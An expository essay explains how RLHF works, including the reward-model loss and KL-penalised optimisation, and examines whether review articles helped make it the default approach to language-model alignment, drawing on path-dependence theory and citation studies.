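# RLHF as the standard approach to aligning language models, and the part review articles played

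## RLHF, alignment and the claim to be examined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare the system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the system more likely to produce answers that score well on those predictions. In the early 2020s, developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, adopted RLHF for "alignment", which broadly means getting AI systems to do what people intend or value. Later writing on language models often treats alignment and RLHF as nearly the same subject, although researchers had worked on alignment before anyone applied RLHF to a language model. Review articles, which summarise a field for newcomers and outsiders, may be partly responsible for this.

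### What a pretrained model does

A language model is first trained to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its developers collect a very large body of documents, mostly from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it gives a high probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. To generate text, a program draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A pretrained model holds a great deal of knowledge, but its training objective does not refer to a user or to a question that needs an answer.

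Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models completed the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave the right name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and a convention on new plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other further training, gave the president's name and dates in office in two sentences. In another of Lambert's examples, a pretrained model asked "What is the capital of France?" may produce similar questions about Germany and Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible document.

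In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI blamed invented facts, biased or toxic text and ignored instructions on the models' training objective. They called this objective "misaligned" because it trains models to predict the next token of a web page, whereas users want them to follow instructions helpfully and safely. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that for many tasks nobody can write down the user's objective, so a model can't be trained on it directly. No one has a formula for whether a joke is funny, for example, but most people can say which of two jokes is funnier, and RLHF relies on that ability.

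### RLHF in three steps

The procedure that Ouyang and colleagues used for their InstructGPT models has three steps, and Lambert treats it as the canonical version.

The first step is fine-tuning on demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors themselves. The developers then trained the pretrained model on these answers, still by next-token prediction. This teaches the model the form of an answer, but because it only imitates the examples, it doesn't learn which of two complete answers is better or which answers to avoid.

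The second step supplies that information by training a reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer together. For one pair of answers, its training loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is:

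loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, "preferred" is the answer the person chose, "rejected" is the other answer, and r(x, answer) is the score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, so σ of the score difference is the predicted probability that a person will choose the preferred answer. Taking the negative natural logarithm, −log, of that probability makes the loss close to zero when the probability is close to 1, and large when it is close to 0.

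Suppose one answer scores 3 and the other 2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose the higher-scoring answer. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose that answer and 1.31 if they chose the other, in which case training shifts the scores more strongly. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula.

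The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which each item has a hidden strength and people's choices reflect it with some noise. The contractors who supplied the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Giving each answer a single score treats their disagreements as noise, even where two people wanted different things.

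The third step is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The fine-tuned model produces answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters accordingly. The objective is:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the model in training, which assigns probabilities to possible answers, and π₀ is the starting model, a frozen copy from the end of the first step. E[ r(x, y) ] is the expected reward, the average score over prompts x and the answers y that π generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over answers that π generates, of the log probability under π minus the log probability under π₀. It is zero when the two models assign the same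 probabilities, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that were improbable under π₀. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgement. Maximising the score without a penalty can produce answers that score well but that people would dislike, a failure known as over-optimisation. Lambert shows that the best possible model under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1. With β at 1, the better-scoring answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. RLHF in this form therefore reweights answers that the starting model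 could already give, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger.

Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards continued accuracy on pretraining text, to limit the drop in performance on standard language tests. They also note that developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs.

### Alignment and oversight

Alignment is an older and broader question than RLHF. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, define its aim as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and cite work on it from 2014, three years before the experiments with Atari games and simulated robots that made RLHF known. They divide the field into four areas: learning from feedback (which includes RLHF), keeping behaviour sound in situations unlike the training data, checking whether systems are aligned, and governance. Ouyang and colleagues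 called the definition of alignment "a vague and confusing topic" with competing proposals. They wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, which is narrower than aligning it with human values.

Oversight means people examining, judging and correcting what an AI system does. RLHF is one form of oversight, in which the contractors judge the model's answers and training on those judgments corrects the model. It depends on the contractors being able to tell a better answer from a worse one. A person can see in seconds whether a reply is polite, but may miss a subtle error in a long computer program. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant for tasks where, as Ji and colleagues put it, effective human oversight is hard to obtain.

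### Reviews, citations and the canon

A review article, usually called a survey in machine learning, gathers the published findings on a topic into a coherent account. The sociologists McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, stress that people writing reviews have to select and interpret, so their accounts need not be neutral. Anyone reviewing alignment, for instance, must decide whether to open with a definition of the problem or with a training method.

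Evidence about the influence of reviews comes largely from citations. The number of citations a paper receives is a common but rough measure of the attention it gets. Small (1973), in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*, defined co-citation as how often other documents cite two documents together. If 50 papers each cite both the InstructGPT paper and an earlier paper on reward models, the pair's co-citation count is 50, and an analyst would infer that researchers see the two as related. Counts for many pairs form a network that shows how researchers in a field connect its papers.

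A field's canon is the small set of works that its members commonly know and that newcomers must learn to cite. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) identifies the canon with the most-cited papers, in one analysis the top 0.1%. Citation counts can show that a paper belongs to the canon, but not whether it got there on its merits, through the success of a product or with the help of review articles.

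### The claim in five parts

The claim about review articles joins five statements:

1. RLHF became the default meaning of alignment for language models.
2. Review articles presented it that way.
3. The reviews helped to cause this and did not merely record it.
4. Workable alternatives lost attention as a result.
5. The priorities of safety research changed.

Showing that RLHF became the default meaning of "alignment" requires evidence of how people have used the word over time, because a method can be in use everywhere without becoming what a word means. Statements about practice are easier to find. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current alignment, used at all the leading laboratories. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers depend heavily on it, though they disclose little about their training. *AI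 Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives the leading place to preference optimisation, a wider family that also includes methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and calls it only "a dominant paradigm". Lambert now counts RLHF as just one part of the training that follows pretraining.

Examples alone can't show how reviews present alignment. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, names an "Alignment Stage" of training and identifies it most notably with RLHF. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) states that alignment procedures mostly take the form of RLHF. The survey by Ji and colleagues, with its four areas, gives a much broader picture. Anyone could support either answer by choosing among these three, so the test needs to select reviews by a stated rule and compare their definitions and the space they give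 to each approach.

The causal statement is the hardest to establish. Reviewers write about what is already prominent, so reviews and the standing of RLHF would rise together even if no reader was influenced by a review. McMahan and McFarland faced the same difficulty in their study of millions of journal articles. They looked for sudden changes in an article's citations after a review cited it, adjusting for the normal rise and fall of citations with age, differences between journals, and how often reviews could have cited the article but did not. A comparable test for RLHF would need similar methods that reviewers did not cover, and firm dates showing whether usage changed before or after the reviews appeared. It would also have to separate the effect of the reviews from that of ChatGPT, whose 2022 announcement named RLHF as its training method. No study appears to have done this.

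Showing that alternatives lost attention requires naming them, showing that they were workable, and estimating how much attention they would otherwise have received. A smaller share of attention is weak evidence in a fast-growing field, because an approach can lose share while more people than ever work on it. Chaudhari and colleagues complain that research is stuck refining the initial design choices of RLHF, but this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and they do not blame reviews.

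Research priorities are decisions about how to allocate people, money and computing power. Publication counts reflect these decisions only roughly and with a delay. Data on staffing and grants from before and after the rise of RLHF would be better evidence, together with the reasons laboratories and funders gave at the time.

Each of the five statements can be false while others are true. Company announcements could have made RLHF the default meaning of alignment without review articles. Reviews could have presented it as the default when their readers already saw it that way. Even if reviews did shape opinion, the alternatives to RLHF may have kept their researchers or gained more. Safety priorities could have shifted because chatbots suddenly had many millions of users, in which case the shift would be real but would not be evidence that review articles influenced the field.

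## Paradigms, path dependence and lock-in

RLHF may have become the default way of aligning language models simply because it worked better than the alternatives. Calling it a "paradigm" or a case of "lock-in" implies more than that. These terms come from history, economics and sociology and describe different situations. Each needs its own kind of evidence, beyond counts of users or papers, which show only that a method is popular.

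### Two senses of "paradigm"

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where he used it loosely. In a 1969 postscript he separated two meanings. The wide one is "the entire constellation of beliefs, values, techniques, and so on" that a scientific community shares, as quoted in Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript*. The narrow one is a single item in that constellation, a concrete solved problem that scientists use as a model for solving others. Physics students, for example, learn to apply the laws of motion by working through the pendulum and the inclined plane. According to Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kuhn named the narrow sense "exemplar" and the wide sense "disciplinary matrix", and regretted having extended the word to cover a whole tradition.

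In either sense, a paradigm gives scientists more than a useful tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists supplying puzzles to solve among a paradigm's functions. Spreadsheets are used throughout science, but they don't supply a field's research questions. For language models, the three-step procedure of the InstructGPT paper is the obvious candidate for an exemplar, but it would take further evidence to show that researchers also share a framework built around it.

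Kuhn thought that observation alone could not settle what a scientific community believes, and that "personal and historical accident" always played a part (quoted in Bernard Lonergan's reading notes, Bernard Lonergan Archive). Two decades after Kuhn's book, economists worked out how such accidents could have lasting effects.

### Path dependence and increasing returns

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when much earlier events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example is the QWERTY keyboard, which began with Christopher Sholes rearranging the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over the typewriter's manufacture in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States still had little more than 5,000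 QWERTY machines. Rival machines without typebars avoided the jamming problem, and some used a layout that David considers more sensible. Yet between 1895 and 1905 their main makers began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists learned from the beginning on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A QWERTY machine was worth more to an office if typists already knew the layout, and learning the layout was worth more to typists if offices owned the machines. As the system spread, it became cheaper to use. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn their skill, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

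Economists speak of increasing returns when an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur (1983) modelled this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive in random order. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each adopter of a technology makes it more valuable to later users. Suppose the natural preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter adds one. While A and B have similar numbers of adopters, everyone chooses their favourite, so the lead grows or shrinks at random. Once A is more than 10 adopters ahead, even users who naturally prefer B do better with A, and everyone chooses it from then on.

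Arthur concludes that the winner of such a process need not be the better technology, and that small incentives may be too weak to reverse the result. He also concludes that nobody can predict the winner from preferences and payoffs alone, and that small early events do not necessarily average out. Under diminishing returns, where popularity makes an option less attractive, market shares are predictable and the effects of early accidents fade.

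### A small model of adoption

A simpler model, without fixed preferences, separates path dependence from the victory of a single method. Researchers enter a field one at a time, and each picks method A or method B. If A already has *a* users and B has *b*, the chance that the next researcher picks A is:

a^g / (a^g + b^g)

The power g sets how strongly existing users attract new ones. With three users of A against one of B, the results are:

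| g | Chance that the next researcher picks A | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Equal shares |
| 0.5 | 63% | Equal shares, reached more slowly |
| 1 | 75% | Shares settle, but at no predetermined level |
| 2 | 90% | One method eventually gets every new user |

At g = 1, a lead neither grows nor shrinks on average. If A starts with three of the four users, the next researcher raises its share from 75% to 80% with probability 3/4 or lowers it to 60% with probability 1/4, which averages to 75%. Each choice also matters less as the field grows. With 300 users against 100, one more researcher moves A's share by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles at a level that depends heavily on the first few choices. If each method starts with one user, every final share is equally likely. If A starts with three users and the other method with one, A still has a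 one-in-eight chance of ending up with less than half. The outcome is path-dependent, but neither method takes over the field, because both keep attracting users indefinitely.

At g = 2, A's average share after the next choice is 78%, so its lead tends to grow. If B stays at one user, its chance of gaining another falls from 1/10 to 1/17 to 1/26 as A grows. The sum of these chances never exceeds 0.38, and the probability that B never gains another user is about 68%. At g = 1, the corresponding chances are 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so B is certain to gain another user eventually. For any g above 1, one method eventually gains every new user, although early luck can decide which.

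The model can include quality as a multiplier. If B is good enough to count double, then at g = 2, with three researchers using A and one using B, the next researcher still picks A with a probability of 9/11, or 82%. Quality alone can also produce dominance. If g is 0 and A is nine times as attractive as B, about 90% of researchers will choose A regardless of what others chose earlier. Knowing only that 90% of laboratories use A is therefore not enough to distinguish this case from the others.

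The model leaves out foresight. David points out that a system can win simply because buyers expect it to, which could make a small early lead decisive. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, also stresses that path-dependent models differ in whether they produce lock-in, as the cases g = 1 and g = 2 do here.

### Lock-in and monoculture

Lock-in is a state in which leaving the prevailing option costs so much that a better one may not displace it. According to the notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, people have reason to stay with an old technology unless the present value of the gain from a new one exceeds the cost of switching. That cost often depends on what others do. For example, the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* describes railways as reluctant to change their track gauge unless neighbouring railways do the same.

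Economists still dispute whether QWERTY was a bad outcome. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the faster Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis call QWERTY's inferiority a myth. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to users' needs and to the technical problems of their time. If Kay is right, QWERTY may still be hard to leave, but it is a poor example of an inferior design winning by accident.

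An epistemic monoculture is a research community that has become narrow in how it seeks knowledge. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, apply the term to a community centred on a few organisations, a constrained line of research and a single standard of success. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, adopt a distinction between uniformity in how people do research and uniformity in their standpoints. A field that uses only RLHF could still contain researchers with very different backgrounds and aims.

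Monoculture describes how narrow a field is at a given time, and lock-in describes how hard the field would be to change. A field can have the first without the second if researchers converge on the best available method but drop it within a year when a better one appears.

### How AI research narrowed

Koch and Peterson traced the history of AI research up to 2021 using 45 interviews, archives and some 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues from 1993 to 2018. They searched the papers for keywords related to five approaches and estimated how quickly researchers published on each.

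*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of a prediction problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a performance measure and a public ranking. DARPA, the US military's research agency, turned to this kind of test in the 1980s, after decades of open-ended grants had produced rival schools of AI with no agreed way to settle their disputes. In its first speech-recognition competition, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. The statistical approach won decisively the following year, although linguists had derided it as "dumb engineering".

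Through the 1990s and 2000s, several families of statistical methods remained competitive. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest on the ImageNet dataset, with an error rate over 10% lower than any competitor's. Publications on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while those on the other methods stayed roughly flat.

Koch and Peterson interpret this as a loss of relevance, since constant output in a rapidly growing field means a falling share. They attribute it partly to career incentives. When researchers must beat the best score to publish, their safest project is a small improvement to the current best method. Large technology companies reinforced the trend because they had the data and computing power that neural networks could exploit.

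The study is good evidence that research became concentrated, and its interviews make the proposed causes plausible, but it does not show that a neglected method would have done better. Other methods were neglected partly on merit, because they could not make the same use of graphics processors and large datasets. Koch and Peterson say the question of whether monocultures are better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge is "unanswerable".

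Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, examine a later stage of this history, when the transformer, a neural-network design first built for translation, spread to images, speech and protein structure. Their argument is philosophical and presents no new data. They doubt that the usual scientific reasons for unification apply to transformers. Physicists unify phenomena that share underlying particles and forces, but transformers have no comparable link to the brain, and nobody yet knows whether one model uses the same internal mechanism for different tasks.

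The argument about path dependence resembles David's account of typing. Programmers have built software around neural networks, researchers have acquired skills and intuitions for using them, and new results attract more investment. Anyone developing a rival has to do without all three. Some rivals would also be difficult to run on standard computers, such as "spiking" networks, which imitate the pulses of biological neurons more closely. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is the best idea.

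Fishman and Hancox-Li's most useful example concerns image recognition. Transformers overtook convolutional networks, an older design, on major image benchmarks. When researchers transferred some recent engineering improvements to the older design, it became competitive on large image datasets. The older design was evidently better than its reputation, but its revival with borrowed improvements also suggests that leaving the dominant design was not prohibitively difficult in this case.

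### When a canon stops changing

Chu and Evans used citations to study what happens to a field's most-cited papers when the field publishes more each year. They covered about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects.

"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" reports that the ranking of a field's most-cited papers changes less from year to year when the field publishes more papers. In a field with 1,000 new papers a year, the predicted correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25. With 100,000 papers a year, it is 0.74. Citations also become more concentrated. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000.

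New papers can still enter the canon of a large field, and those that do usually rise quickly. For papers published in 1980, the predicted median time to reach the top 0.1% was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans consider the faster rise inconsistent with readers gradually discovering a paper through other papers' references. Anyone who argues that reviews slowly spread RLHF would therefore need to explain any early surge in its use.

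Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and referees judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, and that many new ideas arriving at once crowd each other out. Experienced researchers also cite the canon more as their field grows, so newcomers' habits cannot fully explain the pattern. But Chu and Evans acknowledge in the paper's supplementary information that the causation might run the other way, since a field may first settle on a fruitful canon and then grow because of it.

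A field can keep citing the same papers without being locked in to one method. Researchers may cite the InstructGPT paper as background, as a baseline or to criticize it, and only some of them use its procedure.

### The case for convergence

A field with no convergence would have trouble making progress. Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that shared tools let researchers read papers from other specialities and transfer techniques between them. A researcher who joins a laboratory that uses familiar software can start on a new question without first learning another system.

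Another benefit is that results can be compared. Before DARPA's competitions, supporters of rule-based and statistical speech recognition could argue indefinitely. With a common dataset, they had an answer within two years, and because the methods were published, others could build on the winning one. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the deep-learning revolution of the 2010s as a triumph for benchmarks, even though machine-learning researchers broke a rule of statistics by making their test data public.

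A shared test can also weaken a field's agreement on a method by giving an unpopular method a way to prove itself. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning and says that minds began to change only after striking results on a widely understood benchmark. Without such benchmarks, he thinks, acceptance might have taken many more years.

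However, it helps only methods that do well on the chosen test. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that prestige, citations and trust go to the laboratories with the best scores, which draws other researchers towards systems that can compete on the same terms. Fazelpour and colleagues simulated agents that searched for a good combination of research decisions and sometimes copied a more successful neighbour. More copying brought faster gains at first but reduced exploration in the long run, so the community was more likely to settle for a solution that small changes could not improve.

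### Four tests for lock-in

A strong case that RLHF is locked in would require evidence of four things: that early chance events mattered, that adoption made further adoption more likely, that switching away from it is difficult, and that an alternative would have worked at least as well. Only the second looks likely on present evidence.

The early adoption of RLHF was contingent if a small, plausible change in events would have led to a different default. Dated papers, company announcements and participants' recollections can show which options developers considered and why they chose RLHF. Accident would be a stronger explanation if most laboratories copied one successful product than if several reached RLHF independently after comparing it with alternatives. Historians can only partly check this, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without ChatGPT.

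Increasing returns are easier to study. Shared code, public sets of human comparisons and experienced staff should all make RLHF cheaper for the next user, and researchers can date when each appeared. With records of which method each group adopted and when, they could also estimate something like g. But it is hard to separate the effect of having more users from the effect of being better, because a better method also gains users as more people hear about it. Comparison data adds another difficulty, since competing methods can use it too.

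How hard it is to move away from RLHF depends on which part developers abandon. They can already drop the separate reward model and still train on comparisons, which suggests that leaving the original three-step recipe is fairly easy. Giving up human comparisons altogether might be much harder, because companies have organised staff, contractors and data collection around them. Technical reports and staffing records could help settle this where companies disclose them.

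Researchers can compare RLHF with an existing alternative by using the same starting model, budget and evaluation, but not with an approach that never received enough investment to mature. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to know whether alternatives would be more effective is to invest similar time and energy in them. The comparison also depends on the task, because a method that makes a chatbot no more helpful than RLHF does might still be better for overseeing work that people can't judge unaided.

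## What review articles do to the research they summarise

If review articles helped make RLHF the default, they must have changed what other researchers read, cited or worked on. Evidence on whether reviews do this comes from other fields. McMahan and McFarland start from three competing accounts of what a review does.

### Three accounts and what they predict

On the simplest account, a review directs a wider audience to the relevant work and adds little of its own, so every paper it cites should gain readers and citations.

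Another account treats a review as a way of closing a topic. Sociologists of science call a piece of knowledge a "black box" when people use it without examining how researchers established it. Once researchers have settled their disputes, a review can turn the results into a black box. Later authors then cite the review instead of the original papers, or cite nothing.

McMahan and McFarland favour a third account, in which the reviewer picks out a few exemplary papers and presents the rest of the topic in relation to them. They compare the result to a subway map, which shows landmarks and the lines between them but omits most other detail. If they are right, the chosen papers should gain citations while the others lose them.

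Suppose, for illustration, that a topic consists of ten papers, each with ten citations a year before the review appears. The accounts might then play out as follows:

| What the review does | Citations a year afterwards | Average | Median | Co-citation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws attention to everything | 12 for every paper | 12 | 12 | Same shape, more links |
| Replaces the originals | 6 for every paper | 6 | 6 | Same shape, fewer links |
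| Selects exemplars | 20 for two papers, 5 for the other eight | 8 | 5 | New shape, centred on two papers |

Average citations fall in both the second and third rows, so a falling average isn't enough to distinguish black-boxing from the selection of exemplars. We would need evidence on how much the effect varies between papers and whether the co-citation network changes shape.

### Citations before and after a review

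McMahan and McFarland counted only articles in Annual Reviews journals as reviews. The publisher specialises in review articles, and its editors invite recognised experts to write them. This definition treats many reviews published elsewhere as ordinary papers. They accepted this because they reasoned that such misclassification would make an effect harder to find.

The data cover 5.9 million articles published from 1990 to 2016 in the 1,155 journals that Annual Reviews articles cite most. Annual Reviews articles cited about 9% of these articles at least once and 2.4% more than once.

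The statistical model predicts how many citations a paper receives each year, excluding citations from the reviews themselves. It has three levels, with years grouped within papers and papers within journals. Each paper has its own curve of rising and falling citations, and the model estimates any break in that curve from the year after a review cites the paper. It also adjusts for the journal's impact factor and subject, and the paper's length and number of references. Fitting the model to the whole collection was impractical, so McMahan and McFarland used samples of about 144,000 papers, each with at least ten years of citation data. Separate samples gave nearly identical results.

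Reviewers don't choose papers at random, and the kind of paper they choose might have lost citations anyway. McMahan and McFarland's model therefore includes a measure of "reviewability". For each review, they found the other publications that shared at least one reference with it, and counted how often those publications cited each paper the review had left out. A paper with a high count was often cited alongside reviewed work and could plausibly have been in the review. Leaving this measure out changed neither the direction of the results nor their rough size.

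The main estimate is a coefficient of −0.119 for the review variable. Since e^(−0.119) is 0.89, a paper's expected citations are about 11% lower in every later year once a first review has cited it. McMahan and McFarland put the loss after a third review at about 30%, but a footnote on how they scaled the variable implies a smaller figure. The variable is log₂(n + 1), where n is the number of reviews, so it equals 1 after one review, 1.58 after two and 2 after three. The predicted multiplier after three reviews is therefore e^(−0.119 × 2), or 0.79, a loss of 21%. Multiplying the coefficient by three, as if every review added a full unit, gives the published 30%.

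Among papers that at least one review had cited, the median multiplier was 0.617, a loss of 38%. *Literature reviews ‘poach attention’ from original research* (Times Higher Education, 2021) reported this as the average loss, but *Does Research Being in a Review Article Cannibalize Your Citations?* (McMahan, 2021) correctly describes it as the loss for the median paper.

The 11% and the 38% differ because they describe different papers. The 11% applies to a hypothetical average paper in a sample where most papers were never cited in a review. Those papers provide no information about the effect of a review citation and, according to a footnote, may pull the estimate towards zero. When McMahan and McFarland let the effect vary between journals but not between individual papers, the coefficient was about −0.40, a loss of 33%. The 38% comes only from reviewed papers and reflects their particular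 characteristics. The effects also have a long tail of large gains, which raises the mean but hardly moves the median, as in the third row of the table above. For the typical paper cited in an Annual Reviews article, 38% is the more relevant figure.

Around 30% of reviewed papers had a predicted gain in citations. Most of these gains were modest. Only about 12% of the gainers, or fewer than 4% of all reviewed papers, were predicted to more than double their citations. Predictions for single papers may be unreliable, because a paper that became popular after a review for an unrelated reason would also count as a gainer. Still, the wide spread in predictions makes it unlikely that reviews help every paper, or that they reduce every paper's citations equally.

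### Clusters, hubs and bridges

In the second half of the study, McMahan and McFarland examined whether the structure of topics changes. For each article, review or not, they mapped how often other publications cited the works in its reference list together, in the seven years before the article appeared and the seven years after.

They measured two features of each network. Path length is the number of steps from one paper to another along co-citation links, with frequently used links counting as shorter. Clustering is the tendency of a paper's neighbours to be neighbours of each other. If A is often cited with B and with C, clustering measures how often B and C are also cited together. They compared both measures with those of random networks that had the same number of links per paper, so that growth alone wouldn't make a topic appear to change shape.

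Topics that attract an Annual Reviews article typically start as several tight clusters of papers, with a few papers linking them. After the review, path lengths and clustering both fall more than they do for other reference lists. These changes mean that authors increasingly cite the less prominent papers alongside a few central ones, and less often alongside each other.

Topics may develop this way whether or not anyone reviews them, so McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 reviews with articles that had similar reference lists, judged by the size and structure of the network, the age of the cited works and how many citations those works already had. In this comparison, the difference in path length shrank from 0.145 to 0.109 standard deviations and the difference in clustering from 0.208 to 0.070, which removed about two-thirds of the apparent loss of clustering. They found that the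 matched articles were either explicitly reviews themselves or broad statements about a field, so the remaining difference is what an Annual Reviews article adds beyond an ordinary overview.

Papers that become hubs have often bridged clusters beforehand, meaning that authors cited them alongside papers from groups that were rarely cited together. Reviews gave the largest boost to papers that were both central and bridging. For a paper in the top 5% on both measures, the expected rise in centrality was a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. Papers that already had many citations got no extra boost from a review. These effects are small, and most of the variation in which papers rise has other causes.

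One of the study's illustrations is a 1997 review of models that combine climate science with economics and policy. Before it appeared, work on regional policy, uncertainty and the climate itself formed three separate clusters. Seven years later, authors were citing papers from all three together, mostly alongside a few works that had earlier linked the clusters. Research on the physical climate had become better connected to research on policy, but its own cluster had thinned out. McMahan and McFarland picked this case because it shows the pattern clearly, so it is not independent evidence for the pattern.

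### Do the reviews cause the change?

In the newsletter essay *literature reviews and innovation*, Clancy raises the possibility that reviews record changes already under way, much as newspapers report events without causing them. Matching topics on citation statistics can't exclude this, because two topics may have similar statistics even when people in the field can see that one is about to consolidate. Clancy suggests that the ideal test would be to commission many reviews and publish a random selection.

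As a check, McMahan and McFarland repeated their network analysis without any publication that cited the review, and the results barely changed. They take this to mean that reviews shape a field well beyond their direct influence. But if the topic was consolidating for other reasons, authors who never saw the review would show the same pattern.

An earlier study, *The kiss of death?* (Lachance, Poirier and Larivière, 2014), found no effect. It followed biomedical papers from 1990 that were first cited by a review in 1992 or 1995. The share of a paper's lifetime citations that fell in each year did not change significantly after the review, whatever the paper's specialty or popularity. A comparison with clinical research also found no evidence of a loss. McMahan and McFarland do not discuss this result. The two studies may be compatible if ordinary reviews have less influence than Annual Reviews,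 or if gains and losses cancelled out in the earlier study, but nobody has shown that either explanation is right.

*Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals* (Teixeira, Thomaz and colleagues, 2013) provides more direct evidence that authors cite reviews in place of original work. In the study, 15% of the citations of reviews credited the reviewers with other scientists' ideas. This shows that some substitution happens in ecology, but not how many citations the original papers lose overall.

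The best causal evidence comes from Wikipedia and shows the opposite effect. Clancy describes an experiment in which Thompson and Hanley (2019) had graduate students write 98 Wikipedia articles on chemistry and econometrics, then published half of them, chosen at random. Academic papers cited in the published articles later received 91% more citations than those cited in the unpublished ones. An overview can evidently change what researchers cite, here by drawing attention to its sources. A plausible explanation for the contrast with Annual Reviews is that researchers seldom cite Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia article can lead them to a paper without being cited in its place, whereas an academic review can both lead them to the paper and replace it in the reference list.

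No one appears to have repeated McMahan and McFarland's analysis with other kinds of review. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, examined almost 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024, but they measured citations to the reviews, not to the work reviewed. The citation advantage of systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which follow formal procedures, shrank as their numbers rose sharply. Narrative reviews, which are less formal and include most machine-learning surveys, became slightly better cited relative to other papers in their fields.

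### From Annual Reviews to alignment surveys

Most surveys of alignment are preprints, papers posted online without waiting for peer review, and no editor invited them. This matters a great deal when applying the network results to alignment, because the study compared Annual Reviews articles with much the same kind of uninvited overview. McMahan and McFarland conclude that publishing a summary is not enough and that the authority of an Annual Reviews article makes a difference, although they can't say whether that authority comes from the journals or from the prestige of their authors. Alignment surveys resemble the comparison group more than the group whose effect the study measured. They may still have an effect of their own, but the study gives no estimate of it because any effect the two groups share would cancel out in the comparison.

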